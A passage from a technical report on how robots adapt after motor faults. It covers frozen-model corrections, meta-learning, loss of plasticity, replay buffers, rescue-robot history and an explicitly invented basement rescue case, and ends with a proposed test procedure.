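The meaning of the latent state can't change, so the old reward predictor stays valid. A small wheeled robot trained in simulation learned to follow a lane on a real track with about 17 minutes of recorded driving and no new rewards. The test did not involve damage to the robot. The method also assumes that the sensors still work and that their current readings contain everything that matters, including speeds.

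### Small corrections to a frozen model

Freezing the model also reduces the amount of data needed. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm push a box to a target, using a model that predicts what its two cameras will see. The frozen model's success rate fell from 86.7% to 0% when they hid a weight in one side of the box, and to 3.3% when they laid a cloth under half of the track.

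Their method adds small corrections inside the model and another at its output, all trained on three attempts at the task, or 24 camera frames in total. Success rose to 90% with the weight and 100% with the cloth, over 30 runs each. Retraining the full predictor on the same amount of data also reached 100% with the cloth, but only 20% with the weight. The method uses very little data, but the arm needed about 28 seconds to choose each push.

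The corrected model was worse at the original task. In simulation, it succeeded with an ordinary box in 54% of runs, against 85.3% for the frozen, uncorrected model. A robot with an intermittent fault should therefore keep the uncorrected model, which it can do easily because the corrections are separate and can be switched off.

*Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) applies even smaller corrections to the frozen model's inputs and outputs, with about 100,000 adjustable numbers compared with 29 million for Suliga and colleagues. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) corrects the policy's commands instead of a model. In simulations of three walking robots, the correction stays inactive until performance has been poor for some time, and a fixed limit keeps it small. This method is useful where retraining is impractical, but a small correction can't produce a completely new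 gait.

### Adapting in seconds or minutes

A robot can adapt faster still if its makers train the model to be easy to correct. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, did this with meta-learning, which means training a system to learn quickly. At every step, their software corrects the model's weights θ using the last M steps:

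θ′ = θ − ψ∇L

where L is the prediction error over those steps, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, and ψ is the size of the correction. Training chooses θ and ψ so that the corrected weights θ′ predict the next K steps well.

If L is half the squared error at a command of 1, the gradient for the track that drops from strength 1.0 to 0.5 is 0.5. A small ψ of 0.01 moves the estimate only to 0.995, while a ψ of 0.9 moves it to 0.55. In an ordinary network, a correction that large would probably spoil other predictions. Meta-learning is meant to find starting weights that allow a large correction without this damage.

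The team tested this on a small, real six-legged robot with only two motors. They drove it at random for about half an hour on each of three floors. The robot then adapted in under a second to a missing leg, a slope and a towed load, none of which had been part of its training, and followed its path much better than models without this training. On the three familiar floors, adaptation made little difference. The robot worked in a room with motion-capture cameras, and an external computer did the calculations.

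Schoepp and colleagues report that PPO scored 7 to 11 times as high as this method on a damaged ant. But their PPO agent had trained for 600 million steps before the fault, or 139 days at fifty steps a second, while Nagabandi and colleagues used the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours. The damage also differed, so the scores don't show which method learns better.

Nagabandi and colleagues' software returns to the prepared weights after every step. A bad correction therefore lasts only one step, but the robot never stores what it has learned about the missing leg. *ε-WM* is designed to separate brief knocks from lasting changes. Its fast correction shrinks by a fifth at every step, so only 11% of the response to a knock is left after ten steps. Its slow correction builds up if the error persists. In simulation, its prediction errors were 16% to 34% lower than those of the best competing method, but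 the study did not test whether this made a robot move better.

Preparation can go further when a material's possible damage is easy to list. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) worked with soft actuators that lengthen when a motor twists them. The actuators are made from a plastic lattice, which is an architected material, meaning that engineers designed its internal structure to give it particular properties. Because the lattice repeats, the team could describe its damage with 54 yes-or-no entries, one for each place where they might cut or melt it.

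Researchers trained a model on about six hours of data from healthy and damaged actuators and chose 30 representative states of damage. After new damage, the software finds the weighted mix of the model's predictions for these 30 states that best matches the measured forces. For one actuator, this required 30 seconds of data and 7 seconds of computing, and cut the error in the force estimate by 87% on average. For a wrist made of six actuators, it required 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing.

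The team then burned one actuator in the wrist, cut another, and had a robot arm use the wrist to trace a curved surface by touch. With adaptation, the wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path, the same as before the damage. Without it, the wrist lost the surface and never reached the end. The wrist acted only as a sensor, so the test shows that the method restores force sensing but does not show whether it restores movement. The method also needs a reference, such as a force sensor or a known weight to lift, which a robot alone in a void may not have.

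Robots also need to adapt after repairs. When the team glued five cut actuators back together, three became stiffer than when new and two became softer. A robot that returned to its old model after such a repair would again be using an inaccurate model.

In *NeuralActuator*, Dou, Onyemelukwe and colleagues (2026) recalibrated a model of a cheap robot arm's motors. The model estimates each motor's effort from commands, current, voltage, temperature and recent movement. The team recorded 12 new movements, totalling about two minutes, and retrained the model in 356 seconds. The gap between the simulated and real arm's positions fell by about 44%, while the error in estimated forces hardly changed.

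This test covered drift and differences between machines, not damage. In a separate test, the team restricted a joint with rubber bands, but they say recognising the restriction is not the same as diagnosing a damaged motor. The model also needs the measured motor current, which is unknown for commands the robot has not yet given. Training a policy on new movements inside the model therefore requires another model to predict the current.

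### Signs that an update is going wrong

The easiest sign that an update is going wrong is a second crash soon after it begins. In Yang's doubled-gravity test, the restarted agent averaged 171 in the first 30,000 frames, worse than the 268 averaged by the agent that kept everything. To avoid such falls on a real robot, the software can train the new model in the background on recorded data while a fallback gait stays in control. It should switch to the new model only when that model predicts fresh movements better than the old one does.

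Better prediction is not enough by itself, however. Suliga and colleagues trained one set of corrections on the ordinary box and another on the box with the hidden weight. On the weighted box, the first set reduced prediction error 95% as much as the second for the side camera and 72% as much for the wrist camera. But the arm succeeded in only 6% of pushes with the first set, compared with 72% with the second. Most of the error reduction came from fixing general flaws in the model, and only a small part came from information about the weight, which the arm needed to push the box successfully. These success rates come from one training run each in simulation, but the gap is very large.

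The residual can also settle too early. Domberg and Schildbach warn that a model may look finished until the policy starts to explore movements that were rare in its training data. The software should therefore check the residual again after the policy changes and also measure task performance directly, for example how far the robot travels in a minute.

Drift is the hardest problem to notice, because a robot that receives no rewards may predict a high score while doing badly. One check is to save recordings from before the fault, with their true rewards, and periodically run them through the updated model. If its reward predictions for them have changed, the latent state has drifted, and the software should return to an earlier copy of the model.

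When a robot should stop adapting depends on its situation. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that an inspection robot with a bad joint need only learn enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, since further experiments could worsen the damage. A stranded planetary rover may have to keep adapting despite the risk of more wear.

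## Keeping the ability to learn over years of service

A robot that works for five years may have to adapt to dozens of changes, and some of them will be repairs. Suppose the tracked robot's right motor loses half its power in March, and the policy learns to double the right command. In April a technician fits a new motor. The doubled command now drives the right track twice as fast as the left, and the robot veers left. It needs the behaviour it had before the fault, but the retraining in March may have overwritten it. Losing an old skill while learning a new one is called catastrophic forgetting.

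Loss of plasticity is a separate problem from forgetting, and treating it does not cure forgetting. After long training, a network gets worse at learning anything new, so a robot may fail to adapt to its twentieth fault even if that fault is no harder than the second. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN and the related algorithm Rainbow could lose their ability to learn when their tasks kept changing. Changing the function that each network unit applies to its input reduced the loss of plasticity, but the agents still could not reuse past experience effectively.

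An engineer can distinguish loss of plasticity from forgetting by training a new network on data from the latest fault. If the new network learns and the old one doesn't, the old one has lost plasticity. If the old network adapts to the new fault but fails in conditions it used to handle, it has forgotten.

### The ant on changing ground

The reference result is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024). Hernandez-Garcia told the University of Alberta (2024) that networks trained for a very long time "start losing their ability to learn". In the paper's robot experiment, a simulated four-legged ant learned to walk with PPO. Every two million steps, the simulator drew a new ground friction between 0.02 and 2.0 and kept the rest of the task the same.

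In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that standard PPO's reward collapsed after about four million steps, or 22 hours of walking at fifty steps a second. They repeated the experiment with 100 random starts. Adjusting Adam, the rule that sets the size of each weight update, only delayed the collapse. Adding L2 regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small, prevented it.

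Dohare and colleagues got their best results with continual backpropagation. This algorithm scores every unit in the network by how strongly it responds and how large its outgoing connections are, and from time to time replaces a small share of the lowest-scoring units. Each replacement gets random incoming weights, as at the start of training. Its outgoing weights are set to zero, so it doesn't affect the robot's commands until further training changes them.

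### Why networks stop learning

Grieco and colleagues found that much of the ant's collapse comes from a loss of exploration. PPO's policy picks a command and adds random noise to it. The agent also learns the typical size of this noise, σ, which shrinks during training. With little noise, the agent repeats its usual gait and gets almost no data about any other, so it is poorly prepared to adapt after a change.

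Small noise also destabilises training. Grieco and colleagues prove that as the noise level σ shrinks, the steepness of PPO's objective grows at least as fast as 1/σ and its sharpest curvature roughly as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1.0 to 0.1, that curvature rises a hundredfold, and a learning rate that used to be safe can be a hundred times too large. When they shrank the learning rate in proportion to σ², training no longer collapsed, but the ant's reward stalled at a little over 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. When they instead forced standard PPO's noise to follow the course it took under L2 regularisation, PPO matched the L2 result. With the noise switched off, the final policy from continual backpropagation scored 20% below the one from L2, reversing the order that Dohare and colleagues had found.

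The same group then locked the base joint of a simulated arm that had learned to reach for targets. Training recovered quickly if they first reset σ to its starting value. On a real seven-jointed arm with the same joint locked, the policy trained after the reset averaged 0.045 over 50 targets, out of a perfect score of 0.1, and the policies trained without the reset averaged about −0.01. The test used only one policy from each method. They used the large noise only in the simulator, since big random movements would probably damage an already damaged robot further.

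Grieco and colleagues conclude that the noise fully explains why the usual remedies work. That may hold for PPO, but image classifiers lose plasticity too, and they have no exploration noise at all. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, offer an account that covers both. In a simplified network, the error on a new task splits into independent parts, and after K updates each part has shrunk by the factor

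(1 − ηλ)^K

where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature in that part's direction. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 updates, a part with λ = 1 practically vanishes, while a part with λ = 0.01 keeps 90% of its original size. In networks that have trained on many tasks, most values of λ fall close to zero, so most of the error on the next task stays put. Grieco and colleagues describe something similar in PPO, where a few very steep directions come to dominate as the noise shrinks.

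Prakash and colleagues tested remedies on three image problems and the slippery ant. L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation each failed on one of the image problems. Combining L2 with a term that rewards variety in the units' activity worked on all four problems. However, *AltNet* (2025) says that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, so it uses performance to measure the loss.

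Replacing units can itself do damage over a long enough run. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained the ant for 400 million steps, about three months of continuous walking, and changed the friction every 20 million. They counted a collapse when the reward fell by at least 8,000 from its peak and stayed down for four million steps. Every method that replaced whole units collapsed in at least one of its 15 runs. Their own method never did. It pulls each weight part of the way back towards a fresh random value:

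w ← (1 − r)w + r × (fresh value)

The share r is largest for the least useful units and close to zero for the most useful. The result depends somewhat on how a collapse is defined. With a threshold of 10,000, two of the rival methods also had no collapses, although a method that never climbed high enough to fall that far could not have had one.

It is hard to say how soon any of this would affect a real robot. The model car that Domberg and Schildbach retrained needed 10,000 to 40,000 steps per change, so fifty recoveries would take at most two million steps, fewer than the ant took before it collapsed. But a network's loss of learning ability probably also depends on the number of weight updates, and Orsula and colleagues' rover made 184 million policy updates in a single recovery. None of these studies followed a real robot through dozens of recoveries.

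### Two hours of memory

Forgetting is the more immediate danger, because the usual replay buffer is short. Before the simulated fault, Yang's walker had about 150,000 transitions in its buffer. A transition is one step of experience, recording what the robot sensed, what it did and what followed. *DayDreamer* (2022) describes a real four-legged robot that learned to walk in about an hour with a new command 20 times a second. At that rate the buffer covers

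150,000 / 20 = 7,500 seconds

or two hours and five minutes. A buffer of a million transitions covers about 14 hours. When the buffer is full, the software deletes the oldest data to make room, so data from before a fault last month are gone unless somebody deliberately kept them.

There is enough disk space to keep a robot's old data. A robot that works eight hours a day produces about 17 million transitions in a month, which take up 3.5 gigabytes at 50 numbers each. Adding one small colour image (64 by 64 pixels) to every step raises the total to a little over 200 gigabytes. Tests of discarding old data after a single change showed that keeping them in training slows the robot's recovery, but discarding them hurts performance when the old conditions return.

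Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) measured this with the same simulated walker in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In one test, the motors switched between full and half strength every 20,000 frames, much as they would with an intermittent fault. The table gives the average reward after the first change, over five runs.

| Condition | Keep everything | Keep the latest 10,000 | Keep a varied mix |
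|---|---|---|---|
| Motors stay at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor stays dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Half and full strength in turn | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

The varied mix follows *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whose buffer holds a broad selection of past experience. The mix did best or nearly best whenever something changed, but lowered the score by 120 points when nothing did. It still has to be large enough, since an evenly spread sample of only 10,000 transitions did worse than keeping everything, whether changes were permanent or recurring.

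Yang and colleagues also propose a rule for when to discard old records. The motors' response must have dropped by at least 40%, and a record's age must reliably indicate whether it is outdated. They measure the second condition as the probability that a randomly chosen outdated record is older than a randomly chosen valid one, and require at least 0.87. This probability is 1 after one permanent change but close to 0.5 when conditions alternate, in which case the rule keeps everything. The rule picked the better option in 19 of 24 recorded histories, but it was applied with hindsight, using complete recordings of one simulated walker. A robot can avoid much of the risk of discarding old data by moving it from the training buffer to a disk.

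### What each remedy costs

The costs below are rough arithmetic for a network of 10 million weights at four bytes each, or 40 megabytes.

| Remedy | Extra memory | Extra computing | Problem it treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changing important weights | 80 MB | A little in every update | Forgetting |
| Several models | 40 MB per condition | One run of each model when comparing them | Forgetting |
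| Stored data | 2 to 150 MB per ten minutes | Up to double, if half of each update uses old data | Forgetting |
| Small add-on module | 2 KB in the example below | Very little | Forgetting, because the old weights stay fixed |
| Partial resets | One score per unit | Very little | Loss of plasticity |

The penalty on important weights needs two stored numbers per weight: its old value, and how much it mattered. Training then pays for moving weight i away from its old value θᵢ* in proportion to its importance Fᵢ:

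extra loss = (c/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where c sets the strength of the penalty. This can protect a skill the robot uses in one place while it learns another skill elsewhere. It does much less for a repaired motor, because healthy and weak motors need different commands in the same situation, and a policy that can't tell them apart has to compromise. Pinning more weights after every change also leaves fewer free to learn, and Coursey and colleagues' version, which added a safety term, completed few of its arm tasks.

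Separate models avoid the conflict. In *Continual Robot Learning* (Powers, 2023), the agent holds a collection of independent modules, each storing a skill and a way of judging when to use it. Powers also moved a module from one simulated agent to another without loss of performance, which suggests that one robot's experience of a weak motor could be passed to the rest of a fleet. The difficulty is choosing the right model quickly. The software can run every model on the last few seconds of data and pick the one with the smallest residual, which it needs to do only after an alarm.

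The best evidence on real hardware is for reusing stored data. In *ACCRUE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught robot arms a series of assembly tasks and, in the main experiments, kept the last 20 to 100 episodes of each. Before a new task, the software recorded what the current policy would do in those stored situations, and half of every policy update then trained the policy to reproduce those actions. The arms kept about 97% success on earlier tasks and learned each later task with 31% to 69% less robot time than when they started with new networks. The software always had the identity of the current task, whereas a robot with a loose connector would have to work out which situation it was in.

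*Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model* (Hong, Park and Pesaranghader, 2026) describes one of the smaller recent add-ons, a set of 512 numbers that are added to the model's internal predictions and adjusted after every real step according to the latest error. When a simulated walker's motors lost 40% of their strength, its reward fell from 985 to 705, and the correction raised it to 861. The correction made no reliable difference on a healthy body. It helped much less with a one-legged hopper, whose reward fell from 567 to 7 with weaker motors and recovered only to 14. Each error loses half its influence after 693 steps, so the correction should also fade after a repair, but the paper did not test this and reset the correction to zero at the start of every episode.

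Resetting network units can erase skills the robot will need again. A unit that matters only when the robot limps will look useless through months of healthy walking, and the software may reset it shortly before the robot needs to limp again. A robot that uses resets should therefore also keep copies of its old networks.

### A maintenance routine

The healthy recordings have to exist before the fault, so the team should make them at every service, and again whenever the robot has settled after a change. Each entry in the archive needs:

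- every network, copied together, because a policy trained on one model's latent states may misread another's
- ten minutes of fixed test movements, with the commands sent to the motors, the sensor readings and any true rewards
- the normal residual for each of those movements
- the date, the fault, and the parts replaced

With camera images, that comes to about 190 megabytes per entry, or under 10 gigabytes for fifty changes.

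After a repair, the robot should repeat the test movements at low speed while the software checks every archived model against the results. The team can restore the best one if its residual is close to its recorded value. This may not be the model of the healthy robot, since the repaired actuators that Avtges and colleagues tested did not behave like new ones. If no model fits, retraining can start from the closest. For an intermittent fault, the software should keep both models loaded and switch between them.

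Teams also have to choose which network each retraining starts from. If it always starts from the archived healthy network, no network goes through more than one recovery, so loss of plasticity has little time to build up. But the robot then loses what it learned in earlier recoveries, which cut training time by up to two-thirds for Kim and colleagues' robot arms. A reasonable default is to continue from the latest network while it still learns quickly, and go back to the archive when it doesn't.

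To check whether learning has slowed, the team can simulate the same fault every few months on copies of the current and archived networks and count the steps each needs to regain 90% of its earlier reward. Each network needs several runs because recovery times vary widely. The team should also log σ and the share of dormant units, which McCutcheon and colleagues define as units whose average activity is below a tenth of their layer's average. In their ant, that share climbed fastest after 200 to 300 million steps, at about the time the reward began to fall, so it may give little advance warning. Nobody has established how much slowing is too much, but a sensible provisional limit is the point at which the robot could no longer recover within one battery charge.

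## A worked case: a rescue robot in a collapsed building

Few rescue robots work long enough to forget a skill or lose their ability to learn. At the World Trade Center in September 2001, the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue, the average run into the rubble lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds. Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, reports that the robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres into the pile, while a camera on a pole could see about 2 metres in. People steered all the robots, which found several sets of remains but no survivors.

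*The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics*, a 2016 post from Murphy's Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), counts 49 later disasters in 17 countries where people used robots. Ground robots were used in 24 of those disasters, and most were models that had been at the World Trade Center. Carnegie Mellon University took snake-shaped robots to Mexico City after the 2017 earthquake and to Venezuela after the earthquakes of June 2026. People also still drive rescue robots by remote control. According to Stepler (2026), in *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims*, the robot trailed a cable and a person drove it much like a video game. The team told IEEE Spectrum (2017) that its Mexico City searches found no survivors. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* says the team again found nobody alive in three days, but showing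 that a place was empty helped the crews and reassured families.

Drones flew inside buildings in the same disaster. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli drone tech helping Mexican rescuers in Venezuela* describes an indoor model from the company Xtend that flies for about ten minutes. Its software navigates while an operator gives orders, so it has more autonomy than the snake robots had. According to local reports, Xtend's drones helped rescue a man after 72 hours.

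Staged tests are more ambitious. People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026) describes an October contest with 29 teams, in which robot dogs located people through thick smoke and carried loads over debris. In real searches, though, robots are usually used late. FireRescue1's *‘We’re not going to stop’* (2026) reports that when a building collapsed in Brooklyn in November, a voice and a search dog led rescuers to the survivors. Once a dog has shown that somebody is there, a small robot can look into gaps too narrow for the dog.

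### What stops rescue robots

A cable gives a robot power and a reliable communication link, and the robot can hang from it down a shaft, but it also tangles. On the World Trade Center pile, the person handling the cable pulled it about eight times per run to keep it free, and another nine times to help the robot over obstacles. One cable caught on steel reinforcing bars as the robot climbed back from a boiler room, and the crew got the robot back only because rescuers later entered that void.

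In one void, a quarter-inch piece of metal jammed in the eighth-inch gap between a robot's track and its body. In another, heat probably softened a rubber track until it came off. In a damaged building nearby, sprinkler water had turned the dust to mud, and a larger robot could not get to the top of the stairs. Heaps of paper filled many of the voids, and something blocked the camera's view for an average of 18% of each run.

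The only wireless robot that crews used on the pile in those first ten days is the closest real precedent for a stranded robot. Its signal was intermittent for 1 minute 40 seconds and failed completely seven minutes into the run, when the robot was on its way back, about ten metres from the entrance. The crew pulled on its safety rope, but the rope broke and nobody recovered the robot. It had no onboard computer, so it could not have driven out by itself.

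More autonomy would have helped there, but responders generally prefer to steer the robot themselves. According to CRASAR, time pressure and surprises make rescuers want to see what the robot sees and change the plan on the spot. CRASAR also found that one person cannot drive a robot through rubble and search well at the same time, and that operators could drive straight past a victim.

### A map that goes out of date

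A weak track changes the robot's dynamics, and an aftershock also makes its map unreliable. Suppose an aftershock has a 10% chance of blocking each 5-metre stretch of passage, independently of the others. A 25-metre route home then has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of staying open. An aftershock can also open a passage that the robot had recorded as a dead end. The software should therefore mark every stretch, including dead ends, as uncertain until the robot sees it again.

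A route planner such as D* Lite revises the route when it receives new information about an obstacle, but it does not send the robot to recheck an old dead end. That requires something like the clock in Dyna-Q+, which raises the value of revisiting places the agent has not tried recently.

Searched areas go out of date too, and they were never certain to begin with. Suppose a void has a 30% chance of holding a person, and the crew would spot that person four times out of five. After a search that finds nobody, the chance is

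(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.08

so the void still deserves a second look before an unsearched one with a 5% chance. Four out of five may be generous. One view from the World Trade Center showed three sets of remains, and the task force members on site recognised one of them despite watching the tape repeatedly.

Priorities also shift without any change in the rubble. In one case a crane operator opened three tunnels on the pile, and the crew had 20 minutes to look inside before the cranes started again. They sent the faster wireless robot and lost it on that run.

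### Two simulated rescue studies

In *Learning What Matters Now*, Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) tested an agent whose search priorities change. On a grid of 16 squares, the agent had to collect three pieces of information in a set order and then reach a victim. The order changed after 1,700 practice missions and, in a harder version, again after 3,500. Each of the 100 runs had 5,000 missions.

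The agent, CA-MIQ, keeps one table of estimates for task reward and another for exploration. The exploration table gives credit for trying rare moves, visiting places that hold information, and collecting that information in the order currently required. When the agent explores, it takes the highest-scoring move in this table instead of a random one. After a change, it explores more for a while and halves its stored estimates for collecting information. The comparison agents used Q-learning, a standard method with a single table and random exploration.

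| Missions completed | Q-learning | Q-learning, more random moves after a change | CA-MIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change of order | 18.5% | 18.2% | 65.9% |
| Two changes | 12.3% | 13.1% | 50.2% |

The parts of CA-MIQ that respond to the change had little effect on its score. With two changes, it completed 49.2% of missions without the extra exploration and 49.3% without the halving, but only 34.4% without the credit for rarely tried moves. The exploration schedule probably explains this. All the agents explored less and less over the 5,000 missions, but at the first change they were still exploring on about two-thirds of their steps, so more exploration could make little difference. For the Q-learning agents those steps were random moves, which must account for much of their poor score.

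CA-MIQ took 685 missions on average to recover from one change. If each mission lasted as long as the average robot run at the World Trade Center, that would be 77 hours of driving, so a real robot would have to practice in a simulator. If an operator tells the robot the new order and the map is good, an ordinary planner can work out the route without practice.

The second study, from the same university, is *Generalising Rescue Operations in Disaster Scenarios Using Drones* (Xu, Panagopoulos and colleagues, 2025). It simulated a drone on a 20 by 20 grid with 100 obstacles and people in random places. The drone had 200 attempts of 200 steps each on every new layout. The agent remembers the best routes from earlier layouts and earns a bonus for repeating them. If eight in ten of the remembered routes through a square turned right there, turning right earns eight-tenths of the maximum reward.

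With 100 obstacles, the agent's average reward was 7.56, compared with 3.24 for the next best method. With 20 obstacles, the three other methods all did better than the agent. Practice on 40 earlier layouts reduced the number of steps it took to find the first person from 2,751 to 1,252.

The benefit disappeared when the obstacles moved. Two competing methods then earned more reward, and training on 40 changing layouts raised the time to the first person from 917 steps to 1,304. The agent's only input is the square it is in, so a turn it has learned is useless once an obstacle blocks the way. Among moving obstacles, the trained agent needed 819 steps, and a planner that grows a random tree of possible paths without learning needed 842. Xu and colleagues also assume that the drone flies exactly as commanded, so their study does not cover damage.

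### One robot, 40 metres in

This case is invented, as are its numbers except where a source is named. A 15 kg tracked robot is searching the basement corridor of a collapsed concrete building. It has a radio, a microphone and speaker, a laser scanner and a camera on a movable arm. It has no cable, because 40 metres of cable would snag. Its battery holds 150 watt-hours (Wh).

The crew requires the robot to hold back 80 Wh in case it has to stay with a trapped person. Murphy told Uncrewed Systems that freeing someone takes ten hours on average. With its lamp, camera and motors off, the robot can keep its radio and microphone running on 8 watts.

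| Time | Event | Energy used (Wh) | Energy left (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:30 | Searches to 40 metres | 30 | 120 |
| 0:30–0:36 | Right drive fails; robot halts and tests the motor | 3 | 117 |
| 0:36–0:42 | Four trials | 5 | 112 |
| 0:42–0:48 | Drives 14 metres towards the entrance | 9 | 103 |
| 0:48–0:52 | Aftershock; robot halts and loses radio contact | 2 | 101 |
| 0:52–0:58 | Looks for another way out | 7 | 94 |
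| From 0:58 | Stays put as a relay | 8 per hour | Lasts nearly 12 hours |

At 0:30 the robot is driving straight at 0.1 metres per second when the right motor fails. The right track slows to 0.02 metres per second, and because the tracks are 40 cm apart, the robot turns right at 11 degrees per second. Rubble also jolts a healthy robot, so the residual is only two standard deviations above its usual value. A CUSUM alarm with k = 0.5 and h = 12 goes off at the ninth reading, which is 0.45 seconds after the failure at 20 readings a second. If jolts lasted for several readings, the crew would have to set h higher. The robot stops, and because it is tracked and on a level floor, it can safely stay there while it works out how to move again.

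The software sends the crew a message and puts a low voltage across the right motor. No current flows. If a gear had jammed, the motor would have drawn a large current, so the drive is dead and the track can probably still roll.

The robot has never moved on one track, so it must experiment before it can drive home. The crew estimates a 50% chance of getting the robot back if it stays and 80% if it can drive, so trials are worth making if their total risk of losing the robot is below 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 37.5%. Four trials at 2% each carry a total risk of about 8%. After the reserve and the trials, 32 Wh remain for driving, which lasts 21 minutes at the 90 watts needed to drive on one track. To cover the 40 metres home in that time, the robot must average about 0.03 metres per second.

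The operator approves four movements from a short list that the team prepared in simulation. The robot first uses its left track to turn and face the entrance.

| Trial | Forward speed (m/s) | Swing to the right (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Left track alone, 5 seconds | 0.06 | 11 |
| Same, with the camera arm held out to the left | 0.075 | 7 |
| Same, with the right side sliding along the wall, 10 seconds | 0.05 | 0 |
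| The wall slide again, 30 seconds | 0.04 | 0 |

Holding the arm out takes weight off the dead track, so the track drags less, and contact with the wall steers the robot. The last trial repeats the best movement for longer, since short trials can give misleading results. The robot moves more slowly in this trial, but still just fast enough, and this is the speed to use for planning.

At 0:48, with the robot 26 metres from the entrance, an aftershock cuts the radio link. The software now controls the robot without the crew, following rules they wrote beforehand: wait four minutes, look before moving, and never push against anything that might shift onto a survivor.

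The laser scanner shows that rubble has filled the corridor three metres ahead, which was the only way out on the old map. But the software has marked everything the robot has not seen since the shock as uncertain, including a hole in the wall three metres behind it that was listed as blocked at 0:10. The robot has 21 Wh above its reserve, enough for about 34 metres of driving, so it can go 17 metres and still come back. It finds the hole open and follows it for five metres, but reaches a gap 25 cm wide, which is too narrow for it.

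At the gap the radio link returns, and the microphone picks up knocking from the direction of a void that the crew had searched at 0:20. They had found it empty, with an 8% chance that they had missed somebody. If the knocking is ten times as likely with a person there as without, that chance rises to 46%, and the void goes to the top of the list.

The robot stays at the gap, although it has 14 Wh to spare and could keep looking for an exit. Its microphone and speaker are more useful to the crew there than the robot would be at the entrance. The crew can call to the person and send a smaller robot towards the gap on a cable. If the robot had not regained radio contact, it should have gone back to the 26-metre mark, where the crew last knew it was and would start looking for it.

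### How much of this robots can do

| Step | Where it has worked |
|---|---|
| Alarm from the prediction residual | Real model car on a laboratory track |
| Halt at a preset limit | Real, on the Mars rover Spirit |
| Electrical test before movement | Real on Spirit, with engineers making the choices |
| A few trials from a prepared list | Real legged robots and arms |
| Driving on after damage, round obstacles | Real six-legged robot, with a complete map and outside cameras |
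| Checking old dead ends after a change | Simulated mazes |
| Changing search priorities | Simulated grid of 16 squares |
| Choosing to stay as a relay | Apparently nowhere |

Nobody seems to have run these steps as one sequence, in simulation or in rubble, or to have shown a tracked robot working out for itself how to drive with one dead track. Even if each step works alone, the links between them could easily fail. For example, the model car's alarm was tested with a smooth floor and a steady reward, and a robot in rubble would have neither.

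Operators may reasonably prefer a second robot to waiting for a damaged one to adapt. On one night at the World Trade Center, two robots broke down after 13 minutes of searching between them. Two team members fetched a spare from the team's base at the convention centre and used its parts to repair both. The small models weighed 4.5 kg and fitted in a backpack. Rescuers were also impatient, and walked away from the robots several times until the crews learned to keep them switched on and show a picture in under two minutes. Twelve minutes of halting, testing and trials would probably seem long to rescuers, and every trial in a void may disturb the rubble.

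A spare robot is the better answer whenever it can reach the same place. When the route has closed behind the first robot, a spare cannot get there, and the damaged robot's position is most valuable. A team with a limited budget should therefore start with the halt, the low-power relay mode and the rule that makes old map entries uncertain. These need no learning, and in this invented case they helped the person behind the wall more than the four trials did.

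## Testing and approving a robot that re-learns

Before a fire service sends a robot like the one in the basement into a real building, somebody has to test it and decide whether crews may use it. Rescue teams already have test courses for robots. *Statement of Requirements for Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards* (Messina, Jacoff and colleagues, 2005) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered requirements at three workshops, whose participants included members of twenty federal rescue task forces. NIST's *Response Robots* (2010) shows courses that came out of this work, with stairs, gaps, slopes, mazes and confined spaces. People drive the robots through them, and NIST's list of abilities includes mobility, energy and radio communication, but not coping with a breakdown during the run. A tester can still use the courses and add faults.

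### A test procedure

The tester should be independent of the developer and keep the list of faults secret until the end.

1. Ask the developer for every fault used in training, then choose different ones. Include a faulty sensor, a blocked route and a change for the better, such as a dead end that opens, because a robot that relies on prediction errors will miss the last of these. Add some events that are not faults (a knock, a new floor, a speed limit set by the operator) and some runs in which nothing happens.
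2. Introduce each fault at a random time. If every minute carries the same chance of a fault, the time already elapsed gives the software no clue.
3. Repeat the same faults with two comparison controllers, one that keeps its original weights and one trained from scratch on the damaged robot.
4. Restore the same saved copy of every network before each run, so that the runs don't influence one another.
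5. Repair the fault without telling the software and test the robot again. Then bring the fault back.

The fault has to enter the system after the software records its motor commands. If the tester halves a command and the software records the halved value, the dynamics model correctly predicts the slower movement and the alarm never sounds.

Comparing the re-learning robot with a controller whose weights stay fixed shows whether re-learning was worth the risk. Comparing it with a controller trained from scratch on the damaged body gives a rough idea of what that body can still do. Yang's tests of the simulated walker lacked this second comparison. Training from scratch usually takes millions of steps, so it has to happen in a simulator that reproduces the fault.

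A separate series of runs should skip the restoring step and put the same networks through twenty or more faults in a row. Otherwise the test can't show whether the networks gradually lose the ability to learn.

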